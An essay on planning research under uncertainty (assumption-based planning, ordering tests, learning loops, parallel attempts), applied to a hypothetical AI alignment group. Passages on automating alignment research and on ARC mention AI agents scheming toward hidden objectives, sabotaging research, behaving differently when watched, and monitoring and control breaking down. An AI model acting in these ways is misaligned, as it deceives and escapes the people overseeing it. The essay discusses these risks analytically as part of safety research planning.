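Physicists dropped classical mechanics as an account of very small things because it wrongly predicted the light from hot objects and the behavior of electrons knocked out of metal by light, while quantum mechanics predicted both correctly. They didn't have to discuss the foundations of each theory to choose between them. *Disagreements about Alignment*, a forum post, argues that alignment researchers can't count on experiments to settle their disagreements this way. Their agendas often rest on conflicting beliefs about systems that nobody can test yet. For example, some researchers may believe that people will lose the ability to interpret a model's internal workings once it passes human capabilities, and no current experiment could settle that.

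The post therefore proposes that researchers spend some effort on "steering" (examining what the agendas rest on) as well as "rowing" (making progress within one). Advocates would state their assumptions and their theory of change. Critics would then try to build the best case that an agenda will fail even if its researchers do everything they set out to do. The aim is to agree on conditional claims, such as "if this agenda succeeds, it will have helped to align a highly capable system." Researchers could accept that claim and still disagree about which agenda is most promising.

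Stated assumptions should matter more in alignment research than in engineering. An engineer who builds something and sees it work can get by with the wrong theory of why it works. Alignment researchers may not be able to see whether their method works on the system it is meant for until it is too late, so they have to examine the reasons for expecting it to work.

*Disagreements about Alignment* describes the biggest disagreement as a spectrum. At one end, people think a method that aligns weaker systems will align stronger ones, which would make alignment a fairly ordinary science. At the other, people think success on weaker systems is no evidence about stronger ones. The alignment group's central belief puts it near the optimistic end. The group may treat this belief as background, but other researchers would regard it as the main claim the group has to defend.

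The post acknowledges several of the proposal's costs. Harsh critics might rule out a good approach, especially if many people defer to one of them. Researchers who examine foundations also have less time to do research. And two groups can state their assumptions perfectly and still have no experiment that would decide between them. The statements could still help a funder, for example by showing that eight of the ten agendas it supports depend on the same assumption.

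### The chance that everything holds

Suppose the alignment group finds five load-bearing assumptions and thinks each has an 85 percent chance of being true. If they are independent, so that learning about one tells the group nothing about the others, the chance that all five hold is

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44.

Suppose a research plan rests on five independent assumptions, and the group is 85 percent sure of each. The chance that all five are true is about 44 percent, so the plan more likely than not contains a false one. With ten such assumptions, the chance that all are true falls to about 20 percent. To be 90 percent sure of all five, the group would have to be about 98 percent sure of each. The calculation applies only to load-bearing assumptions, meaning those the plan can't do without. The group should therefore first apply the negation test, which checks whether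 the plan would still work if a given assumption were false.

### Which assumption to test first

Now suppose the group can test its assumptions one at a time and will abandon the plan at the first failure. The order of the tests affects how long the group works on a doomed plan before finding out, but not whether a plan survives, because it must pass every test.

Test A takes six months and has a 20 percent chance of showing that its assumption is false. Test B takes one month and has a 50 percent chance. If the group runs A first, it always spends six months, and 80 percent of the time it goes on to spend another month on B:

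6 + 0.8 × 1 = 6.8 months on average.

If it runs B first, it always spends one month, and half the time it goes on to A:

1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 months on average.

The general rule comes from an exchange argument, which compares an order of tests with the same order after two neighboring tests are swapped. Let *c* be the cost of a test, *q* its probability of failure, and *P* the probability that the group reaches this pair of tests.

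1. With A before B, the pair costs *P* × [*c*_A + (1 − *q*_A) × *c*_B] on average.
2. With B before A, it costs *P* × [*c*_B + (1 − *q*_B) × *c*_A].
3. Subtracting the second from the first leaves *P* × [*q*_B × *c*_A − *q*_A × *c*_B].
4. The swap has no effect on other costs. The group has already run the earlier tests, and it reaches the later ones only if both A and B pass, which is equally likely in either order.
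5. So B should go first whenever *q*_B × *c*_A is greater than *q*_A × *c*_B, which is the same as saying that *q*_B / *c*_B is greater than *q*_A / *c*_A.

If an order breaks this rule, the group can save time by swapping two neighboring tests. It can keep swapping until the tests run from the highest failure probability per month of testing to the lowest. That figure is 0.5 for B and about 0.03 for A.

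In *Time-critical testing and search problems*, Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues (2021) credit this result to three researchers who found it independently between 1960 and 1969. They also note that the US Air Force had drawn attention to the problem in the 1950s, so this advice for researchers has partly military origins too.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt applied similar reasoning to research projects in *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018). He used to do the easy parts of a project first, then hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and throw most of the work away. He recommends starting with whatever is most informative per unit of time, which isn't always the hardest part, because a hard task may be slow but almost certain to succeed.

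One of his examples shows that the best order can depend on when failures come to light. An easy task takes 30 minutes and fails 10 percent of the time, while a hard one takes four hours and fails 60 percent of the time. If people learn the result only at the end of a task, the easy one should go first, because its failure would save 240 minutes, or 24 on average, while the hard task's failure would save 30 minutes, or 18 on average. But if a failure is equally likely to appear at any moment, the task with the higher failure rate, −ln(1 − *q*) / *c*, should go first. The hard task's rate is slightly higher, at about 0.0038 per minute compared with 0.0035 for the easy one.

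A group can therefore do better by redesigning a test to reveal failure sooner. Steinhardt calls this "de-risking". Before spending weeks preparing a large dataset, for example, he would download a few thousand examples and look through some by hand. The alignment group could likewise look for a two-week version of test A that would catch the most likely failures.

Steinhardt says he made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach and then finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes also helped. This is one researcher's account of his own work, so the mathematics is a better reason to follow the advice than his track record.

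### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The figure of 44 percent assumes that the group's five assumptions are independent, which real assumptions rarely are. If they tend to be true or false together, the chance that all five hold could be as high as 85 percent. If no two ever fail together, it could be as low as 25 percent, because five separate 15 percent chances of failure add up to 75 percent.

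The rule for ordering tests also fails when assumptions are dependent, since the result of one test changes the odds on the others. In *Sequential testing problem*, a review of this field, Ünlüyurt (2025) reports that finding the best order for dependent tests is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every large case. With five tests, a computer could compare all 120 fixed orders, but it would need a probability for each of the 32 combinations of true and false assumptions, and I doubt any research group could supply them. It is more practical to run the test that looks best, revise the estimates, and choose again.

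Some tests also have to wait for others. For example, the group must build a supervision technique before it can check whether people use it well. Test results can be wrong, and sometimes there isn't time to run the tests in sequence. Agnetis and colleagues prove that, in their model, a deadline is the only reason to run tests at the same time. An alignment group that expects much stronger systems within a few years has a deadline, so it may be right to start A and B together even though this wastes effort on average.

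The probabilities are a further problem. Tan and Nagarajan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing*, call it unrealistic to assume that anyone knows them exactly. They give each test a range of possible failure probabilities and look for the testing order with the lowest expected cost in the worst case. The ranges are meant to come from statistical data, which a group studying systems that don't exist will not have.

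The best order for the tests often stays the same even when the estimates are wrong. If the group is right about test A, then B should go first unless its chance of failure is below one in 30. Members who put that chance at 20 percent and members who put it at 80 percent would disagree about the plan's prospects but would still agree to run B first. When one test takes far fewer resources than another, rough guesses are probably good enough.

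The assumption that a failure ends the project is the least suited to open-ended research. Creemers, De Reyck and Leus (2015), in *Project planning with alternative technologies in uncertain environments*, note that project plans usually cover only the scenarios in which the project succeeds, and they model projects with more than one way to reach their objective. Having an alternative can reverse the best order of the tests. Suppose that if B fails, the group can spend three months on a substitute that is sure to work, and that it needs the result of A in any case. With A first, the average is now 6 + 0.8 × (1 + 0.5 × 3) = 8 months. With B first, the group does best to run A next and build the substitute only if A passes. That takes an average of 1 + 6 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 = 8.2 months. B is still quick and likely to fail, but the group now has to do A even if B fails.

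Before using the ratio, the group should ask what work it would have to stop if each assumption failed. If a failure would only send the group in a new direction, and most of its other work would still be useful there, testing that assumption is less urgent than the ratio suggests.

### A plan to automate alignment research

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, examined a much larger plan than the alignment group's. Many people hope that AI agents will do a growing share of alignment research. In the version Bowkis and colleagues sketch, developers first build agents that can run experiments and write code, and confirm that these agents aren't scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. People and agents then study the next, more capable generation and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming. If this safety assessment is good enough, the developers deploy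 the new agents, which help to assess their successors. People hand over more of the work at each step.

Bowkis and colleagues ask whether the plan could fail because honest research produces a convincing assessment that is wrong, and they find several premises doubtful. They set aside two other ways it could fail: the agents might sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next generation.

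The plan's supporters have to assume that measurable proxies reveal whether a system is aligned. Developers can't put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they rely on honesty tests, experiments on deliberately flawed models and similar evidence. Someone then has to judge what those results imply about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning it has no clear criteria for success and people's judgment about it is systematically flawed.

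They also doubt that human reviewers will catch the agents' errors. Developers train agents on human approval, so the surviving errors will tend to be ones that people miss. Agents may make mistakes that no person would make, such as choosing a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents that share training data and parameters may also repeat one another's errors. Reviewers will have far more research to read, and some of the arguments may be beyond human understanding.

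Even correct papers could add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. As an invented example, if each paper had an independent 20 percent chance of being misleading, the chance of all ten being misleading would be about one in ten million. If instead all ten mislead when the shared theory is false and none do otherwise, and the theory has a 20 percent chance of being false, that chance is 20 percent. Dependence can make a plan that needs five things to be true at once more likely to work, but it badly weakens evidence that looks strong because there is so much of it.

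Scientists have usually recovered from errors like these by continuing to test. For much of the 19th century, physicists believed that light waves traveled through an invisible ether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues don't think alignment researchers can rely on the same process, because developers might deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the mistake. Shimi raises a similar doubt about iteration, which Bowkis and colleagues apply to a specific plan.

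Carlsmith (2025) defends the plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one of the proposals behind the sketch, arguing that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. People may also learn to discount AI-written research, in which case slow progress would be a bigger problem for the plan than false confidence.

An experiment has since supported part of the plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small models, including deception and flattery. For all ten, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. On the seven problems where experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. However, the researchers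 could not revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Chen and colleagues chose these problems because they already had public benchmarks, and contrast them with the hard-to-supervise tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Another version of the paper has the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The result is good evidence that agents can do useful alignment work when someone can score it. It doesn't show whether agents can judge what the scores mean for a much more capable system.

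Some of that judgment is testable now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so that only the researchers know the answers. Such a test takes fairly little work and the agents might well fail it, so it should come early. The premise that later research will correct a wrong assessment has no comparable test, because the decisive evidence might come only after deployment. Under RAND's timing rule, developers should hedge now against that premise being wrong, perhaps by keeping some lines of research that don't depend on the agents or the theory used in the rest.

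## The case for planning methods rebuilt around learning

One member of the alignment group would gladly examine the group's assumptions, but not with a method built for an army. Several management researchers would agree. They think a planning method should suit the kind of uncertainty its users face. A bakery that can't predict next year's flour price can still plan for a range of prices. A company with a new material may not know what anyone would use it for, and the alignment group may not know which experiment to run in March, or whether supervision is even the right aim. For cases like the last two, the researchers developed methods in which the plan is mostly a schedule for finding things out.

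### Working backward from a result

*Discovery-Driven Planning* (1995), by the management professors Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan, introduced a method meant to expose the implicit assumptions managers make when they plan a new venture as though it were an established business. Its main example is the Kao Corporation's entry into floppy disks. MacMillan told Knowledge at Wharton that the only thing he knows about a new venture's plan at the start is that it is wrong. Planners using the method still begin with a firm target, though they may change it later.

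MacMillan, van Putten and colleagues (2006), in *Using Real Options Discipline for Highly Uncertain Technology Investments*, work through the case of BioBarrier, a company with a new molecule for disinfecting surfaces in hospitals:

1. The managers decide what result would justify the trouble. They want an operating profit of $10 million a year, equal to 20 percent of sales.
2. They work backward from it. Sales must reach $50 million, and costs can't exceed $40 million. At $50 a gallon, $5 less than the nearest competing product, the company must sell a million gallons a year.
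3. They list what the company would have to do to sell that much. If one salesperson can sell 3,750 gallons a year, it needs 267 of them. Adding up all such items puts costs about half a million dollars over the limit.
4. They number every assumption behind these figures, 23 in all, and replace uncertain ones with a range from lowest to highest.
5. A computer varies all the assumptions at random within their ranges, many times over, to show which ones matter most. Four of them account for about 90 percent of the variation in forecast profit.
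6. The managers assign each assumption to one or more checkpoints, such as a pilot plant or the first large orders, so that they can test it before they spend heavily.

Like RAND's negation test, the simulation in step 5 shows whether an assumption matters, but it also shows how much. The published table mistakenly lists seven sales calls a day, but the figure of 3,750 gallons works out to six. With seven, the company would need only 229 salespeople. Writing down every number lets readers catch errors like this one.

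Checkpoints also control the money. Suppose it costs $25 to develop a technology and another $200 to build it at commercial scale, and there is a 5 percent chance that it works and brings in $4,000. If managers commit the whole sum at the start, they can expect to lose money:

−225 + 0.05 × 4,000 = −25.

If they spend the $25 first, and the $200 only if the technology works, the same project looks very good:

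−25 + 0.05 × (4,000 − 200) = 165.

The difference comes entirely from being able to stop. MacMillan and colleagues insist that the argument holds only if stopping is cheap and the company actually does it. At each checkpoint, they would have the company pay only for the next stage, and only if the project is still worth more than that stage costs.

A research group can use some of this without a profit target. Rita McGrath writes that planners may define success as social impact or a change in people's behavior. The alignment group might define it as having people check everything an AI system produces. If the system writes 10,000 pages a day and a reviewer can check 50, the group needs 200 reviewers for that one system. MacMillan jokes about plans that turn out to require 5,000 percent of the market, and a supervision plan could be just as impossible. In that case, ten minutes of arithmetic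 might save the group a year. But the arithmetic depends on the group's definition of success, which may change.

### Planning when the end is unclear

In *Implementing a Learning Plan to Counter Project Uncertainty*, Rice, O'Connor and Pierantozzi (2008) argue that discovery-driven planning assumes "a level of clarity about the end game that does not exist" in breakthrough projects. They define these as projects that could produce entirely new capabilities, a fivefold improvement or a 30 percent cut in costs. BioBarrier knew it would sell a disinfectant to hospitals, and it could look up what hospitals paid for one. Without a known customer, it would have had no price to put into step 2.

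MacMillan could answer that the target is provisional. That defense seems reasonable when a rough target leads people to useful questions, as it did with the 200 reviewers. It is weaker if the team would have to invent the target. Twenty numbers derived from an invented target may look like knowledge, and people will then spend their time refining them.

Rice and colleagues propose a Learning Plan, which starts from what the team doesn't know. They sort the unknowns under four headings, because technical teams like to work on technical problems and tend to ignore the rest.

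| Kind of uncertainty | What a company might not know | What the alignment group might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Whether the science is right and the product will work | Whether supervision that works on weak systems works on strong ones |
| Market | Who wants the product, and for what | Whether any AI developer would use a technique that slows its models down |
| Organizational | Whether senior managers will go on supporting the project | Whether the group's host institution will let it change direction |
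| Resource | Where to find money, skills and partners | Whether it can get access to advanced models and people who can study them |

The team then works through a template with 12 steps:

1. List what the team knows and doesn't know under each heading.
2. Rate how critical each unknown is: high, medium or low.
3. State an assumption about each one.
4. Think of several ways to test each assumption.
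5. Choose the tests that should teach the most for the money and time they take.
6. Agree on what result would prove or disprove the assumption.
7. Set tasks and a timetable.
8. Run the tests.
9. Work out what the results show, and replace any assumption that has failed.
10. Check what the results mean for assumptions under the other headings.
11. Decide how they affect the project as a whole.
12. Decide what to do in the next round.

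Each pass through the template is a learning loop. A team can start one without a settled plan because it looks for assumptions in the gaps in its knowledge, whereas RAND's analysts found them by reasoning back from a plan's choices. Step 10 also addresses a weakness of ABP for research, which is that ABP considers most failures separately. If the alignment group discovers that strong systems behave differently when people are watching, that one finding may force it to revise half its list.

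When Rice and colleagues asked people on breakthrough projects how they measured progress, one answered "learning per dollar spent," and the idea for the method came from that answer. This measure resembles the rule of testing first whatever has the highest chance of failure per month of work, but it also counts results that redirect a project without ending it. However, nobody has a unit for learning. The alignment group could estimate the chance that a test will end its agenda, but it would struggle to say whether it had learned twice as much from one surprising result as from another.

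Rice and colleagues leave that judgment to a review board. After each loop, the board looks at the results, agrees with the team on the next assumptions to test, and ties funding to the plan for the next loop. A board with no experience of such projects will find it easiest to cancel them, so they recommend recruiting veterans and outsiders, such as retired venture capitalists who know the field. The alignment group might recruit someone who has seen several research agendas change course and a few fail. The group could also set a time limit for each loop in advance, as an interpretability team at Google DeepMind does for exploration.

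In the experience of Rice and colleagues, teams need three or four loops before the way forward is clear enough for discovery-driven planning, but they give no data for this figure. If it is roughly right, the two methods hardly compete, because a team would use one after the other.

### What the company cases can show

The Learning Plan came from a seven-year study of 12 breakthrough projects at ten large companies, including IBM, General Electric and DuPont. The researchers visited each company for a day of interviews, then called the project teams every year for five years, so they recorded most events as they happened, before anyone knew which projects would succeed and could adjust their account to fit.

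The study gives good reason to look beyond technical problems. In nine of the 12 projects, whether work continued depended on money from outside the company. All but one of the projects lacked at least one essential skill. But the teams weren't using the Learning Plan, which the researchers drew up by watching them, so the study can't show that the plan helps.

Rice and colleagues describe companies that adopted the approach. Eaton, an industrial manufacturer, began using it in 2002 for a hybrid electric truck. The project team explored the market by riding along with a package delivery driver from 5 a.m. to 5 p.m. They saw that drivers were concentrating hard on their deliveries and needed a responsive vehicle that didn't break down. The team had expected to sell the truck on fuel savings and lower emissions. These still mattered, but the team now put much more work into reliability. It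 brought in a reliability consultant, and its manager paid rewards to members who found design faults. It also hired electrical engineers, because Eaton was short of the skills it needed. In early 2004 the project moved into one of Eaton's regular divisions, which went on to sell hybrid transmissions to FedEx and others.

Another Eaton team learned from its first loop that the company it thought of as its customer was a potential competitor. This is the article's best example of what the method can do. Nobody had questioned this load-bearing assumption, and the team could have run laboratory tests for years without discovering that it was wrong.

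At the chemical company Air Products, a project team replaced its polymer scientists with synthesis specialists after finding that the existing material wouldn't meet a major customer's needs. Air Products credited the method with halving the time to develop or cancel a project. A manager in one of the case studies said deciding whether to continue had taken six months, when it would previously have taken two years.

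None of these companies ran similar projects without the Learning Plan for comparison, and ride-alongs and rewards for finding faults might have helped under any method. Pierantozzi had been director of business development at Air Products, and MacMillan told Knowledge at Wharton that the company was probably the most successful user of discovery-driven planning. Air Products is therefore a showcase for both methods, and we can't tell from its record which one helped, if either did.

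These projects were also less open-ended than the alignment group's work. Eaton's engineers could change almost anything about the truck, but they still wanted to sell trucks, and they would eventually find out whether anyone bought them. The alignment group may revise even its idea of success, and it has no equivalent of sales to show whether it succeeded.

### When the next action is unknown

ABP seems to depend on planners knowing what they intend to do. Under the Learning Plan, a team has to know only its next few tests. In *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management*, Pich, Loch and De Meyer (2002) went further and asked what a team should do if it can't describe what might go wrong.

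In their model, a project's payoff depends on the state of the world and the team's actions. The team chooses those actions using its own picture of which events are possible and what causes what. It can plan well if the picture contains everything that matters. The picture may be inadequate because something important is missing, which they call ambiguity, or because so many factors interact that nobody can work out what an action would do, which they call complexity.

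Loch, Solt and Bailey (2006), in *Diagnosing Unforeseeable Uncertainty in a New Venture*, represent the state of the world as a list of factors, ω = (*w*₁, …, *w*_N), of which the team has noticed only the first *n*. The team plans as if each of the others had some fixed value, without realizing that it has assumed anything. Nobody can write down such an assumption until they have noticed the factor it is about.

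The Circored plant in Trinidad, the first of its kind, used hot hydrogen to turn iron ore into iron. De Meyer, Loch and Pich (2006), in *Management of novel projects under conditions of high uncertainty*, report that the planners drew up detailed lists of risks, with preventive and backup actions. Hardly any of the listed problems occurred. Instead, material stuck to the pipe walls and dust circulated where it shouldn't have. Each repair took days because the engineers had to cool the plant, remove the explosive hydrogen and heat everything up again. For more than a year, the project manager kept telling the board that the next repair would fix the plant. The project got new leaders in the spring of 2000, and the plant was running successfully in March 2001.

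De Meyer and colleagues blame the lists for making people think they had dealt with every risk. Perhaps the board would have been just as impatient without the lists, but the backup actions were useless because each was meant for a problem somebody had predicted, and the same would be true of most hedging actions in ABP.

Pich and colleagues describe three ways for a team to respond to what it doesn't know. They call them instructionism, learning and selectionism.

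| Response | What the team does | When it fits | What a funder can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions | Plans its actions in advance, including backups that particular events will trigger | The team knows which factors matter and can work out their effects | Whether the team met its targets |
| Learn as it goes | Acts, watches for surprises, then revises the plan and perhaps the goal | The team's picture probably leaves out something important | What the team has learned, and what it will try to find out next |
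| Run parallel attempts | Pursues several approaches and chooses the best one afterward | Too many factors interact to compare the approaches in advance | How the attempts are doing, and whether to stop any |

A company moving earth for a housing development in California used more than one of these methods. It knew that soil type and moisture would affect the work, but the site had too many possible combinations to plan for each one. The managers met every week to revise the plan based on what the diggers had found. They understood the factors involved in these revisions, but when the diggers came across prehistoric ruins or a rare animal, the managers had to rethink the operation and had no earlier plan for doing so.

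Pich and colleagues argue that their set of responses is complete because evolution has produced no others in three billion years. Some animals follow fixed rules, such as growing fur in winter. A few can learn, and others produce large numbers of varied offspring, some of which survive. The comparison doesn't prove much, because the researchers chose the categories themselves.

### Choosing between learning and parallel attempts

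Cost sometimes determines which approach makes sense. If every prototype costs as much as an airliner, a company will build one and try to get it right the first time. If attempts are cheap but hard to learn from, it makes sense to run several. De Meyer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches when both are cheap.

Where costs are similar, the choice between parallel attempts and trial and error depends on ambiguity and complexity. Sommer and Loch (2004), in *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, simulated a project as a search for high ground on a rugged landscape. They found that if the searchers don't know about some of the factors, the best number of parallel attempts may fall as complexity grows, whereas researchers who study computer search had found that harder problems call for more. In a more complex project, the missing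 factors interact with more of the known ones, so the team learns less from each attempt about which approach is best. Sommer and Loch also found that a team facing such unknowns should prefer trial and error if it can't run its parallel attempts under realistic conditions.

Suppose the alignment group tries three supervision techniques on today's models and keeps the one that works best. If stronger systems learn to recognize when people are checking their work, that technique might be the worst of the three for supervising them, and the group would have discarded the better ones based on a test that didn't account for that ability.

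Sommer, Loch and Dong (2009), in *Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies*, looked for the same pattern among 58 startups in Shanghai. Ordinary risk planning was enough where both complexity and unforeseeable uncertainty were low. Where unforeseeable uncertainty was high, trial and error had the most potential. Where complexity was high as well, parallel attempts did better, but only if the company could wait to choose until it saw how each attempt performed in the market.

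According to an early account by Loch and colleagues, each startup filled in a ten-page questionnaire and took part in a two-hour interview. The researchers measured everything after the fact, including how much each company had relied on planning, learning or parallel attempts. Founders may remember a change of direction as learning if their company did well and as confusion if it did badly. The study still supports the theory better than a collection of success stories would, because the researchers compared companies that had worked in different ways.

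The alignment group probably faces high uncertainty and high complexity, which would favor parallel attempts, but it can't meet the condition about real performance. It could keep all three techniques alive until better evidence arrives, if it has the resources. Otherwise the results favor learning first. De Meyer and colleagues also advise teams in this position to learn enough to reach fairly stable ground before starting parallel attempts. But Pich and colleagues say that urgency favors parallel attempts, and a group that expects much stronger systems within a few years is in a hurry. In 2002 they admitted that nobody knew precise rules for choosing, and the Shanghai results don't provide one for a group that can neither wait nor run a realistic test.

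A group can plan different parts of its work in different ways. Loch and colleagues argue that people can often tell where they are ignorant, even if they can't say what they are missing. Their example is Escend, a software startup that had spent $16 million by the time the venture capitalist Elaine Bailey took charge in 2003. Bailey divided the company's problems into ten areas. She set targets and deadlines for familiar problems, such as overspending and the sales team. She suspected that the serious unknowns were what customers needed, whether the industry was ready for the product, and perhaps what the product should do. For these, her team kept a whiteboard of assumptions and questions, which they revised as they talked to people across the industry.

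Surprises turned up in the areas Bailey had picked out and not in the others. In October 2003 she told her board that the original business model wouldn't work but that she thought she had a better one. The company was still doing well when Loch and colleagues wrote the paper. Bailey co-wrote it, and people tend to find surprises where they look for them, so the case shows only that such a diagnosis is possible. The alignment group could copy it with little effort, by running its hiring and computing budget on an ordinary plan and saving the learning loops for its belief about practicing on weaker systems.

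### Backups that fail together

Someone with an unreliable car can ask to borrow a neighbor's, but the alignment group has no known fallback. If practicing on weaker systems turns out to be useless, nobody can yet say what would work instead. Pich and colleagues treat parallel attempts as a hedge for this situation. The team tries several approaches in the hope that at least one will work despite whatever the team failed to foresee.

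The hedge doesn't protect against problems that affect every approach. Loch and colleagues mention drug companies that develop backup molecules in case the leading one fails. If the leading molecule is toxic, a backup may save the project. But if all the molecules act on the same protein, and that protein has little to do with the disease, they will all fail.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each approach has a 30 percent chance of success. If three approaches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

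1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 percent.

Now suppose all three depend on a premise that has a 50 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each approach succeeds 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. If it is false, they all fail. Each approach still has a 30 percent chance on its own, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to

0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) ≈ 47 percent.

Adding more approaches of the same kind cannot raise the overall chance of success above 50 percent. A fourth would add about two percentage points, while an approach that doesn't need the premise would add about five, even with only a 10 percent chance of success. So a project that looks weak by itself may be the best one to add.

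*Returning to ARC* (2026) makes this kind of argument about current alignment research. The post, whose author had just returned as executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sorts most of the field's work into three groups. Researchers in one group try to influence what AI systems learn from their training. The post calls these efforts promising but "very correlated with one another." All of them would fail if very capable systems always learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the details.

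Other researchers build monitoring and controls to stop a system from doing harm. The author expects many of these methods to break down at about the same time, when people can no longer recognize malicious behavior even if someone points it out. The remaining group works on detecting misalignment. Detection could support regulation or a slowdown, but developers who find a problem may have only the other two kinds of method to fix it. The author guesses there is a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

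ARC is meant as the backup. It wants to explain, step by step, how a neural network's internal calculations produce its behavior, and to use those explanations to predict what the network will do in new situations. The plan depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which the author thinks very likely. The second is that finding these explanations is not much harder than finding the behavior was, which the author thinks is less than 50 percent likely. Overall, the author gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete, and estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

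The post is also a recruitment notice, and its numbers are one person's guesses. A commenter objects that most of what developers do to align their models is ordinary reinforcement learning, which doesn't fit any of the three groups. Elsewhere in the comments, the author concedes a more serious point against ARC, which is that existing methods might be good enough in principle but fail because developers apply them badly. If so, perhaps people should improve those methods rather than build a backup.

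ARC's bets aren't fully independent of everyone else's either. If superhuman AI arrives next year, there may be no time for ARC's explanations or for better monitoring. But ARC doesn't need people to recognize malicious behavior when they see it, and it has stated its two main assumptions clearly enough for others to attack them. The author also thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to 12 months if the technical bet is wrong. That counts in ARC's favor if bets are judged by learning per dollar.

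The alignment group can apply the negation test to all its projects at once. It supposes that practice on weaker systems teaches people nothing about stronger ones, then crosses out every project that would fail as a result. If its only projects are three supervision techniques, it will cross out all three. A small group may reasonably accept this, because it can't be good at everything and has to bet on something. A funder that supports ten such groups has less excuse, since it can also pay for work that doesn't depend on the assumption.

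## Whether the methods need a fixed goal

The Learning Plan lets a team start before it can say what success would look like. ABP seems to need a fixed goal, although its inventors recommended it for planning with unclear goals. When they got poor results from it, it was because the plan's drafters had not yet had to make any choices.

### Plans with uncertain ends

Dewar and colleagues compare two plans an army might make. When it plans for next month, it knows its goals and can predict its circumstances fairly well, so it mostly has to choose the best means. They call this means-uncertain planning. Planning for 2050 is ends-uncertain, because the army can't even be sure what its goals will be. They consider Assumption-Based Planning (ABP) the better tool for ends-uncertain planning.

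The length of a plan is only a rough guide to how certain its goals are. For most of the Cold War, American planners were reasonably certain that the Soviet Union would remain the main threat for another 10 to 20 years, and their goals usually became uncertain only about 25 years out. After the Soviet collapse, the Army faced uncertain goals in much shorter plans. The alignment group might give up on supervision after six months, so its goals are uncertain almost from the start.

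Dewar and colleagues left out of ABP a plan for the case in which every assumption holds, so that planners would keep thinking about their ends. They could easily have added one, but such plans are full of schedules and equipment, and when ends are uncertain those details "threaten the contemplation of alternative ends." People who have a ten-year timetable may stop asking whether they still want to reach its goal. Dewar (2002) repeats the warning in *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*.

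Planners using ABP therefore get a few actions to take now and some signposts to watch. Because each action belongs to a particular assumption, they can tell which actions to reconsider when that assumption changes. Dewar and colleagues contrast this with the common practice of preparing for a single worst case that contains every known threat. With that practice, if one threat goes away, planners can't tell which preparations to drop without planning all over again.

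This only partly answers the objection that ABP requires a settled goal. The RAND analysts focused mainly on assumptions about things the Army couldn't control, whereas a research group may change its goal because of its own results.

### A wish list without a budget

Dewar and colleagues also found that ABP works better the more complete and realistic a plan is. Their example is the Army Modernization Memorandum, the Army's plan for modernizing its equipment. Early on, its drafters ranked all the improvements the Army should consider, without regard to cost. The analysts learned very little from applying ABP to this list, because it covered just about anything that could happen and so the assumptions they found were very general. An army that can buy everything doesn't need to assume that one kind of war is more likely than another. Even the ranking meant little, since with unlimited money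 the Army would buy the last item as well as the first.

Officials later worked out what the Army could afford, and several agencies reviewed and adjusted the list. The resulting plan defined what would be important much more narrowly. Dewar and colleagues judged this version ready for ABP, but they don't report what an analysis of it found. The case is therefore decent evidence that the method fails on a plan without choices, but weaker evidence that a budget would have fixed the problem.

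Dewar and colleagues most want to use Assumption-Based Planning (ABP) on plans for a distant, uncertain future, but they admit that this conflicts with their advice to use it on detailed plans, since these plans are the least detailed. They answer that a plan needs only as much detail as its level of the organization requires, and that what matters is how close it is to implementation. A two-page plan can be ready for ABP if the planners have decided what to spend money on and what to give up.

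ABP seems to work without a fixed goal, but it does need commitments, meaning decisions that use money, time or people that could have gone elsewhere. The question for research is therefore whether a program makes such commitments.

### What a research group has committed to

The alignment group could find some of its assumptions by looking at how it spent the past year, without settling its final goal. It may say it wants AI systems that people can supervise, but that goal is compatible with almost any experiment, so its commitments reveal more. Suppose it has hired people who run experiments with human reviewers, built software around today's models, and turned down a colleague who wanted to study how to limit what an unwatched system can do. It is then betting that people will still help check AI work, that later models will be similar enough for the software to remain useful, and that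 limits on unwatched systems can wait.

The rejected colleague is the easiest of these to overlook, because groups rarely list what they decided not to do. Dewar and colleagues count such decisions as evidence too, since they think a plan's subtler assumptions come from the options planners rejected as well as those they chose.

Researchers also make choices by accident. A group may study a particular model because a student already had it running. An analyst who worked backward from that choice could credit the group with a belief nobody held. However, the negation test identifies what the plan depends on, whatever people believed when they made it. If the results would be worthless unless other models behave the same way, the group is relying on that similarity even if nobody thought about it.

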